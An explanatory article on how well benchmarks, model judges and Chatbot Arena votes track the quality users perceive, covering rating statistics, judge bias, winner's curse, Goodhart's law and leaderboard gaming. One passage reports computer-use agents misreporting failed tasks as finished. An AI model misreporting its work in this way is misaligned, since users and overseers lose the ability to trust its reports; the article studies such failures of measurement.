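# Do benchmarks and automated graders measure the quality that users perceive in AI models?

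## What benchmarks, automated graders and user votes record

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI models. The scoring is usually done by an automated grader, which is any program that scores a model's answers without a person. Some graders only compare the answer with a key or run a test on code the model wrote. Others are language models that rate a single answer or choose between two. A language model used this way is called a model judge or, in the research literature, an "LLM-as-a-judge".

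User-perceived quality is how good a model seems to the people who use it, which shows in their choices, ratings, reports and continued use. It is surely related to benchmark scores, since a model that fails at arithmetic will annoy people who need arithmetic done. How closely the two are related is an empirical question, and the answer matters in practice because developers rely heavily on automated scores.

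Developers use benchmarks and automated graders mostly because asking people is slow and expensive. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, describes the routine for choosing between versions of a customer-service agent: a language model plays the customer, a model judge scores the transcript, and the team promotes the version with the higher score. This costs a few cents per transcript, while a controlled study with people for every change of prompt or setting would take far too long. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), question sets with known answers were still the most common kind of evaluation partly because they are cheap and reproducible. Automated testing can still be expensive. The evaluation in *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) took about 1,520 hours of graphics-processor time and $2,400 in fees to run 18 voice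 models through about 16,000 test items.

Developers use these scores to train models as well as to decide which ones to release. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The reward model then scores the answers of the model in training, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Many developers now get the preferences from a model judge instead of people. Automated scores also make up much of the safety reports that companies publish with new models.

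### One request, six measurements

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that did most to establish the use of models as judges, opens with an example conversation. A user asks what happens if the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market and gives four options, a question taken from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. The user then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Two models reply: LLaMA-13B, which was trained only to continue text, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations.

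**An exact-answer benchmark** can score only the first question, because the follow-up has no answer key. The correct answer is option A, that the money supply will increase. One model printed the option and the other wrote a sentence with the same content, so someone has to decide whether a sentence counts. If it does, the models score the same. The benchmark doesn't measure the difference between their follow-up answers. LLaMA's three "examples" were all variations on increasing the money supply, while Vicuna wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. People strongly preferred chat-trained models to the raw models they were built from, but the scores of the two barely differed on benchmarks like MMLU.

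**A rubric scored by a model judge** can cover the follow-up. The judge gets one answer and a written description of what a good answer contains, and returns a mark estimating how well the answer fits the description. Small differences between answers may not affect the mark, and it can shift when the developer changes the judge model. Where a correct solution exists, the developer can give it to the judge as a reference. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths problems in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

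**A pairwise verdict by a model judge** records which of two answers the judge prefers, or a tie, but not how good either answer is. Zheng and colleagues instructed the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard length and order. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. On the bond question, GPT-4 chose Vicuna's answer and called it "relevant and accurate". The answer was relevant, but GPT-4 missed an error that many users would also miss. Vicuna had said that when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, rates on mortgages and car loans may go up. In fact, the purchases push bond prices up and interest rates down.

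In a **blind preference vote**, the person who asked the question judges the answers. The best-known source is the public site Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks one, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one seems better. The site shows the models' names after the vote, and only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. By 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes. Each vote records which answer a person liked better on a question of their own choosing. It doesn't record why, and it usually misses anything the person learned later, since conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the data up to January 2024. The user who asked about bonds would most likely vote for Vicuna long before a mortgage offer showed that the advice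 was wrong.

**A satisfaction rating** needs only one model. Gan and colleagues collected 776 ratings of seven models by having recruits talk for ten minutes with a voice assistant picked at random and then rate it. The recruits complained of wordiness and robotic speech, which counted for little in the benchmarks. A rating covers a whole conversation, unlike a vote on a first answer. But it has no built-in comparison, so someone who has never used a better assistant may be content with a poor one. People also use scales differently, and Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because they saw no way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard.

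**Whether the user returns** is behaviour that product teams can log for everyone without asking users anything. The log doesn't record why they return. People come back out of habit or because their employer pays for the product, so a return is very weak evidence of the quality of one answer on bonds.

### The parts of user-perceived quality

Immediate preference, satisfaction and continued use are different measures. Immediate preference is which of two answers a user chooses just after reading them. Satisfaction is how the user feels about an answer or conversation on its own. Continued use is what the user does over the following days and months. A fourth measure is the user's belief that the task succeeded, for example that the flight is rebooked or the essay has no errors left. The same user can score high on one of these and low on another. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) recall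 in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* that Netflix once tuned its recommendations for clicks and found that clicks did not lead subscribers to stay, which was its goal.

All four parts are separate from actual success. Bodhwani and colleagues had three raters read 150 transcripts in which agents handled airline and retail requests, and used a mostly rule-based check of the shop's or airline's database to establish whether the agent had done the job. Of the conversations the raters marked as satisfactory, 57.5% had failed. The researchers had picked the sample to include many failures, and 57.3% of all the conversations in it had failed, so the raters' satisfaction did not predict success. The raters also scored respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return, and none of these scores predicted success noticeably better.

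The raters were reading about somebody else's flight, with a language model playing the customer, whereas a real passenger would discover a mistake at the airport. Still, in a separate set of maths tutoring sessions, 38.7% of the conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 were incorrect. The raters seem to have missed failures because they lacked information. When a model judge also received the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the booking system, 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in that larger pool.

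Assistants can also complete a task without meeting the user's needs. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), assistants left at least one need partly or wholly unmet in 43.8% of the 4,594 conversations where they completed the task and the benchmark scored the user's needs. Some users had asked for a brief recommendation and a chance to respond, but got a comparison of the options. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf, found full successes that left users dissatisfied and failures that looked finished because the agent misreported the outcome. The users in both benchmarks are language models playing a character, so their "satisfaction" is itself an automated score. These results are good evidence that task completion and user satisfaction can differ, but weak evidence of how often they differ for people.

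### From votes to ratings: the Bradley–Terry model

Votes arrive as separate wins and losses, while a leaderboard needs one number per model. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical tool for paired comparisons, supplies it. Each model *i* has a rating *r*, and the chance that a voter prefers model *i* to model *j* depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

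Two models with equal ratings each have a one-half chance of winning a vote. Suppose 100 people compare models A and B. Sixty prefer A, ten prefer B, and thirty call it a tie. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the site counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so A has 75 wins and B has 25. The rating gap that gives A a 0.75 chance of winning is the natural logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.10. Leaderboards convert this gap to a chess rating scale, on which 400 points mean odds of ten to one, so A leads by about 191 points. Gaps near the top tend to be smaller. In December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 1217 and an older GPT-4 1153, a 64-point gap that corresponds to winning about 59 votes in 100.

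With many models, a program searches for the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most probable. It can then rank two models that were never compared directly by using the opponents they share. The method relies on the strong assumption that each model has one fixed strength, whoever is voting and whatever they ask. LMSYS adopted it in place of Elo, the chess rating system, because Elo gives recent games more weight and most models do not change from week to week, though it noted that companies can alter a hosted model without notice.

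The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so, as Lambert notes, adding 500 points to every model changes no prediction. First place therefore means that voters preferred this model to the others on offer, even if they thought little of all of them. Voters can press "both are bad", but a scale built from differences can't record that they disliked both models. Who the voters are is a separate issue, as are the distortions of arena rankings that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes.

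### Validity, reliability and three questions

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A word count is perfectly reliable but a very poor measure of how good an essay is. According to Thomas and colleagues, a reliable measure can be invalid, but an unreliable one cannot be valid because its results are partly luck.

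Search engines, the field Thomas and colleagues work in, provide a good example of careful work with an invalid measure. Links between pages are extremely helpful for ranking results, but several teams that tested them in the early years of a standard web-search evaluation concluded that they were useless or worse. The evaluation's tasks and its criteria for a good result did not resemble what people do on the web. Human judgment is also an imperfect measure. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which assessors judged near-identical documents for the same need and agreed with their own earlier verdict only 76–85% of the time.

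Whether a score is a valid measure of user-perceived quality is too broad a question to answer, and studies that appear to contradict each other have often addressed different versions of it. It helps to ask three narrower questions.

Item-level agreement is how closely a score matches people's judgments of individual answers. Researchers report it as a percentage or as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It matters most to someone who wants to find and fix individual bad answers.

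Ranking agreement means that a score orders models as people do. Agreement on individual answers does not guarantee it. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can still rank models wrongly if its errors on the other 10% all favour one model. A less accurate judge can get the order right if its errors fall evenly across the models and it grades enough answers. Models of similar quality are also harder to rank. Bodhwani and colleagues' main judge ranked 25 agents in nearly the order of their true success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is an identical order. But most release decisions are between models that are close in quality, and among pairs of agents whose success rates were within ten percentage points of each other, the judge picked the worse agent 31% of the time.

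To find out whether raising a model's score also benefits users, researchers have to change the model and measure both effects. Comparing existing models at one point in time cannot settle the question. Bodhwani and colleagues ran a version of this test in reverse. They degraded a single agent step by step, for instance by cutting its conversations short, until its success rate fell from 0.66 to 0.05. The satisfaction scores stayed almost flat. Human raters gave one transcript that broke off in the middle of the task 4.6 out of 7, the highest mark of any degraded version.

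## Why a score can rise while users see no improvement

Psychologists cannot measure intelligence or extraversion directly, so they have to show that their test questions reflect the trait. Benchmark designers have the same problem with "reasoning" or "helpfulness". For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, using the kinds of validity that psychologists distinguish. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

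### Content, convergent and predictive validity

Content validity is how fully a test covers the important parts of the ability it is named after. AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark built from AIME questions would therefore not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Such borrowing is common in their sample, where 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from readily available datasets and another 27.0% took some. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

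Two tests of the same ability have convergent validity if they give similar results. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that finds items for a given use among 70,000 benchmark items. They compared how eight models ranked on a specialised test and on items from other benchmarks that people had judged relevant to the same use. On knowledge of the Hindu religion, models at the top of a multiple-choice test could fall almost to the bottom on items that involved completing a passage. Some reversals came from such changes in format or scoring. Others arose because two benchmarks used the same term for different tasks. "Solving puzzles", for example, covered both counting coloured objects on a desk and helping someone with a crossword.

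A test should also correlate less well with tests of other abilities, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats as part of the same requirement. A mathematics benchmark that correlates as closely with poetry scores as with other mathematics scores is probably measuring something more general than mathematics. Agreement between two measures can also mislead. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a relevance score for search results matches users' clicks only because both go up when the search terms appear in a page's title.

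Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome it should predict, such as user satisfaction. It is the most important kind of validity for judging whether scores reflect the quality users perceive. Thomas and colleagues recommend checking scores against the judgments of people who know the subject and had the need themselves. They also recommend deliberately degrading a product, as Bodhwani and colleagues did with their agent. Thomas and colleagues have done this in web search with spelling correction and the handling of synonyms. Benchmark papers seldom run such checks. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

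### A test's mix of tasks and the users' mix

A benchmark score is an average, so it depends on how many tasks of each kind the test contains. Suppose that coding makes up 70% of a benchmark but only 20% of users' requests, and that the rest of both is help with writing. A new version of the model succeeds on 10 percentage points more of the coding tasks and 2.5 points fewer of the writing tasks. Even if the grader marks every answer correctly, the benchmark score rises by 6.25 points (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2.5) while average success on users' requests doesn't change (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2.5 = 0).

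The same mismatch occurs within a single category. When Diddee and colleagues searched their collection for tests of writing a function in Python, 87% of the results were relevant. For Go, only 10% were. A model judged relevance, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a plain keyword search showed the same trend. A company that writes its software in Go therefore learns much less from a "coding" score than it might expect.

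A benchmark may need to match the wording of users' requests as well as their topics. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which a search evaluation's standard queries and crowd workers' queries on the same topics led to different conclusions about the search systems. In another, the wording of the query caused more variation in scores than the topic or the system did. If chat models behave similarly, scores on tidy, complete questions could be a poor guide to how well a model handles hurried messages that leave out much of the context. No single mix of questions is correct either, since different users ask for different things.

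### How a more accurate judge can reverse a ranking

Now suppose the test has the right tasks and the only problem is the grader. Users compare models A and B on 2,000 pairs of answers and prefer A's answer in 1,100 of them, or 55%. Two AI models then judge the same pairs.

The even-handed judge errs at random on 20% of the pairs. It picks A in 880 of the 1,100 pairs where users prefer A, and in 180 of the 900 where users prefer B. That gives A 1,060 wins, or 53%, so A still ranks first, but by a smaller margin than among users.

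The lopsided judge is wrong on 25% of the 1,100 pairs where users prefer A, but on only 10% of the 900 where they prefer B. It therefore picks A in 825 pairs from the first group and 90 from the second. That gives A 915 wins out of 2,000, or 45.75%, so B scores higher.

The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. A team that chose its judge by agreement with users would choose the lopsided judge, which agrees with them on 1,635 pairs (81.75%), over the even-handed judge, which agrees on 1,600 (80%). But 275 of the lopsided judge's errors go against A and only 90 favour it, a net loss of 185 wins for A. The even-handed judge's errors mostly cancel, with 220 against A and 180 in its favour, a net loss of 40.

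Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the general formula. Let *b* be a model's true score, here the 0.55 of pairs in which users prefer A. Let *p* be the judge's accuracy on those pairs and *q* its accuracy on the rest. The gap between the judge's score for the model and the true score is

$$\text{bias} = (1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)\,b$$

For the lopsided judge, the bias is 0.10 × 0.45 − 0.25 × 0.55 = −0.0925, which is the drop from 55% to 45.75%. Bias can change the order of a leaderboard only if it differs between models, and the agreement rate gives very little information about that difference. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with agreement rate *r* can have a bias as large as 1 − *r* in either direction. In the example, agreement would have to exceed 95% to guarantee that A stayed ahead. When a judge scores each model separately, it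 can overrate one and underrate the other, so its disagreement rate on each must be less than half the gap between them. Leading models often differ by only a couple of points, so guaranteeing their order from agreement alone would take more than 99% agreement on each.

That is a worst case, and most judges' errors will not fall in the most damaging places. But they tend to when the grader is weaker than the models it grades, which is a common situation. Suppose a team uses the grader's answers as the answer key. Whenever a better model gets a question right that the grader got wrong, the better model's answer is marked wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that on two-option questions, if the graded models are right wherever the grader is right, the ranking is exactly reversed. They also tested a more realistic case, using Llama-3 70B, which had 79% accuracy on the MMLU benchmark, to produce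 the key for the ten best models on that benchmark in July 2024. The ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that in web search, model judges placed every search system built on a language model above the "oracle" reference systems, reversing the order that human judgments gave. The usual tests of judges can miss this kind of fault. In *JuStRank* (2024), Gera, Boni and colleagues note that those tests count a judge's errors without looking at which system wrote the answers. The researchers tested how well 48 judge configurations ranked systems and found that the judges that were better on individual answers were not always better at ranking.

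### When errors average out

The even-handed judge is a fair defence of imperfect graders. If a judge errs at the same rate *e* whichever model the users prefer, model A's share of the wins becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \left(b - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1 - 2e)$$

As long as the judge errs on fewer than half of the pairs, errors of this kind shrink the gap between two models but never reverse it. A smaller gap takes more data to detect. A 55% share exceeds 50% by more than the usual 95% margin of error after about 380 votes, while a 53% share takes about 1,070 verdicts. Model verdicts are so cheap that using them is usually worthwhile even though more are needed.

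*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader result for graders that mark each answer as good or bad. With enough answers, such a grader recovers the true ranking if it does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model, even if it wrongly accepts answers more often than it wrongly rejects them. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge whose prompt contained mostly examples of accepted answers accepted answers at a rate 20 to 30 percentage points above the human consensus. This would badly mislead someone who read the score as a pass rate, but the leaderboard would still be in the right order if the judge were equally lenient with every model. The lopsided judge doesn't meet the condition of equal error rates, because its error rate depends on which model wrote the better answer.

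The guarantee also fails once there are three or more marks, even if the judge treats all models alike. On a scale where 1 is bad, 2 is adequate and 3 is excellent, a judge might be unable to tell adequate from excellent and give both a 3. If one model always writes adequate answers, its true average is 2.0, but the judge gives it an average of 3.0. If another writes excellent answers 60% of the time and bad ones 40% of the time, its true average and its average from the judge are both 2.2. The judge therefore ranks the second model well below the first, although its true average is higher. Vossler and colleagues show that without some trustworthy labels, no amount of data can rule out this kind of mistake. In their experiments on five datasets, the rankings held up under different assumptions about the judges only in some cases.

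In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five models re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed only modestly with individual votes (Cohen's kappa of about 0.3), yet each ordered just 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the voters. We would expect this if their errors favored no particular system and so averaged out over many comparisons. GPT-6 Luna, with its reasoning turned off, had a kappa of 0.05 and ordered 15 of the 36 pairs differently.

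Collecting more verdicts helped only where the judge's bias was mild. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of systems in which voters preferred one side at least 60% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably reproduced the voters' choice on 22 of them from 25 verdicts per pair. Luna failed to do so on 16, even with up to 100 verdicts. It leaned heavily towards Anthropic's systems, and collecting more verdicts only gives a more precise estimate of that bias. A consistent judge can still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that two judges in commercial use scored above 0.95 for consistency on repeated tests, but their verdicts depended heavily on which answer came first.

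### Picking the highest score

Even when errors average out over a fixed set of models, they stop doing so once developers choose models by their scores. A team typically tries many versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest. It helps to write the score *S* of each version as a sum:

$$S = Q + B + N$$

*Q* is the quality that users would perceive. *B* is systematic bias, anything about the version that the test consistently overrates or underrates, including strength in tasks that the test overrepresents. *N* is noise, the luck that changes when someone repeats the test with new questions. Any of the three can give a version the top score, so picking the top scorer selects for all of them.

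Suppose a team tests 100 versions, and that quality *Q*, bias *B* and noise *N* vary independently across versions, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winner will score about 4.3 points above the typical version. Each term contributes a third of that, so users get an improvement of about 1.4 points. If the team retests the winner on fresh questions, the noise goes away and the lead drops to about 2.9 points. Half of that is still bias, which retesting can't remove.

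As a product matures, quality accounts for a smaller share of the winner's lead, because the versions being tested become more alike in quality while the test's biases stay just as large. If the standard deviation of *Q* falls to 0.3 points and nothing else changes, the winner still leads by about 3.6 points, but users gain less than 0.2 points, which few of them would notice.

Statisticians call the inflated score of a selected winner the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulated leaderboards and found that a correction could remove much of the inflation, but that models half a percentage point apart remained hard to rank. Bean and colleagues found statistical tests or error estimates in only 16.0% of benchmark papers. They also note that selection operates across a whole field. When many teams work for years to raise scores on the same benchmark, the techniques that survive are those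 that suit it, even if nobody cheats.

The problem can occur even when predictions are accurate on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a statistical model is accurate overall and the analysts follow good practice, including randomised data and separate samples for fitting and checking. The option with the best predicted outcome is still worth nothing, because choosing the maximum leads the analysts to a region with very little data, where the model's predictions are wrong.

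### Training on the score: Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

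Training a model on a score is a much stronger form of selection than picking the best of 100 finished versions. Picking is limited to versions that already exist, while reinforcement learning repeats the cycle of answering, scoring and adjusting thousands of times and can produce kinds of answers that no earlier version gave. This repetition also makes the grader's bias matter more relative to its noise, because random grading errors mostly cancel across cycles while consistent ones add up. If the grader slightly overrates long answers, each cycle can make the answers a little longer.

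*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways in which a score can diverge from the goal it is meant to measure, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mildest, "regressional", occurs in the example of the 100 versions. A basketball coach who recruits on height alone will get better players than average, but the tallest recruit is probably not the best. In the "extremal" case, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the score and the goal rose together. For example, some added detail improves an answer, but ten pages of it ruin the answer.

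In the "causal" case, the score tracks something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of answers as an example. Careful answers may tend to be longer, but adding words to a careless answer doesn't make it more careful. In the "adversarial" case, somebody exploits the measure on purpose. Thomas and colleagues describe how Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz did this in a 2024 search evaluation. They knew the evaluation used an automated grader called UMBRELA, and they entered a system that sorted its results by UMBRELA's own output. The system got a good rating.

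The damage from optimising a score depends on how large its largest errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher score still tends to mean higher quality, but the improvement is smaller than the score suggests. If huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, a higher score tends to mean lower quality among the very highest scores. A check on typical answers could easily miss this reversal, because it affects only the extreme scores that training pushes models towards.

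In experiments on training against a reward model, quality has tended to rise at first and then fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes this pattern in earlier work, which measured true quality with a fixed model standing in for human annotators. The early gains explain why developers train on such scores. But the score can keep rising after quality has started to fall, so a developer who watches only the score can't tell when to stop.

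## How well preference votes represent users

A developer who suspects that a score has stopped tracking quality usually checks it against Chatbot Arena's ranking. That ranking is also a measurement, and it depends on who votes, what they ask and which models the site shows them.

### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers, so researchers have to infer who they are from what they type. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, which suggests that developers are heavily overrepresented. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings, such as "hi there", and 205 asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", a question people use to test models. Arena also limits prompts to 12,000 characters (*The Leaderboard Illusion*), so nobody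 can vote on how well a model handles a long contract.

Other groups of voters ask for different things. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from votes by registered users of the company's chat application, which occasionally offers them a second, anonymous answer mid-conversation. Only 12.4% of their prompts were about coding. These users are not typical of the public either, since 88.6% have a college degree and their median age is 31. Versions of Claude that reason at length before answering beat the standard versions on hard prompts, but most prompts were fairly easy, so this did not raise their rank.

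It is harder to establish how long voters spend reading, but some of their choices look arbitrary. Arena's voters picked a winner in 79% of the comparisons that began with a bare greeting, where the answers barely differed. Jung and colleagues also looked at 2,143 maths problems where two model graders agreed on which answers were correct. When only one answer was right, voters picked it 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, which may be reasonable because one correct explanation can be clearer than another.

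Votes also miss what people learn about a model over months of use. In Scale AI's data, GPT-5 Chat led the votes in September 2025, but people used GPT-4.1 most on the platform. Usage also depends on how long a model has been available, so the difference is weak evidence about which model people would rather keep.

### Private testing and unequal access to data

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, examined about two million Arena votes on 243 models. Its authors include staff of Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard. They found that some companies tested many unreleased variants under private names and published the score of only one. By their count, Meta tested 27 variants and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, while academic laboratories tested none. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks.

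Publishing only the best of many scores produces the winner's curse. To see how large the effect might be, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that may publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. LMArena's stronger objection concerns the size of the gain. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested gains of 50 to 100 points from 10 or 20 variants, but this result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants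 would differ. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

New votes remove the luck but not the bias, meaning anything voters reward that doesn't make a model more useful. LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, which assumes that no such bias exists. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected that LMArena had skipped the main issue, which is that a company able to hide its failed attempts has a strong incentive to game the site. LMArena did promise to mark a model's score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten variants at once, until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

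Companies also learn from the prompts that Arena sends to their models. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. LMArena answered that open models account for 40.9%, and accused the researchers of leaving out models like Llama. But the paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, so its total for open models is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that these models tend to come from the largest companies.

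To estimate how much Arena data helps a model, the researchers trained a small model three times, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena's users, its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Its score on the knowledge benchmark MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is graded by a model rather than by people. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data helps a model on prompts like Arena's, but not how many more votes the model would win.

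Retiring models can also distort the rankings. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry method compares models through shared opponents, which works only if old and new votes measure the same thing. But non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that was good at Russian or Chinese keeps a rating from the period when few people wrote prompts in those languages. In the paper's simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through a shift in tasks changed the ranking of the others too.

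### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. In its announcement, reproduced by Willison, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put Maverick in second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The downloadable model was a different version. The Decoder (2025) reported that LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

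In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also tightened its rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's defence that the rules had not expressly forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview excerpted by Willison that the released version ranked lower because it had not been tuned for the arena. He said Meta would be guided mainly by its products rather than the arena.

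The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. Its answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The episode shows how far a company can move a model up the ranking by tuning it for this one audience, but it doesn't prove that the experimental version was worse, since voters did choose its answers. The released version did poorly with other voters too, tying for last among the 13 models on Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2025.

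### Adjusting for length and formatting

Arena had already begun trying to separate presentation from content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe a method called style control, which adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j + \gamma z)}}$$

Here *z* measures how the two answers differ in style, and *γ* measures how strongly voters respond to that difference. For length, *z* is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) give *z* = 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give only 0.02. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. A program estimates the ratings and the style effects together from all the votes.

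Suppose model A writes answers twice as long as model B's and wins 60% of the votes between them. Without style control, A leads by 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. If *γ* for length is 0.9, length accounts for 0.30 of that lead. The remaining 0.11 means A would win about 53% of the votes if the answers were equally long.

When Arena controlled for style features such as length in August 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length influenced votes far more than the other features. Scale AI's users also preferred longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Scale AI's users also favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps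 because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought.

The adjustment can remove real differences in quality. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer and better than a bare answer, but the formula may attribute part of its advantage to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that settling it would take randomised trials. Some users also want more detail. The unadjusted ranking is closer to what users see, while the adjusted ranking estimates which model they would choose if the answers looked alike. That estimate is useful to a company that can change its product's formatting.

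### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones and recalculated the ratings. Deleting 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena.

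This is a worst case, because the method removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead. Removing the same number at random would almost never change the leader. The result mostly means that the top two models were practically tied, and a user would lose little by choosing either. But companies advertise first place, and a ranking this close is also easy to manipulate. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred fake votes changed the top ranks. Rankings based on model judges weren't systematically more robust than those based on human votes. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written questions, were harder to change by removing votes.

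### Do people agree on which model is best?

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between voters as noise around one shared ranking. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tested this by computing a separate ranking for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry ratings and 0.43 with Elo ratings computed from the same votes, where 0 means no relationship. They concluded that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

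Much of this could come from having too few votes per person. The 115 users averaged 59 prompts each, spread over 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six of a typical user's comparisons. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. If all the users had identical tastes, and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, each person's ranking would still correlate with the true one at only about 0.6. For someone with 25 votes, the correlation would be about 0.45. The 15-point spread is an assumption, but the calculation shows that an average of 0.43 is compatible with fairly modest differences in taste.

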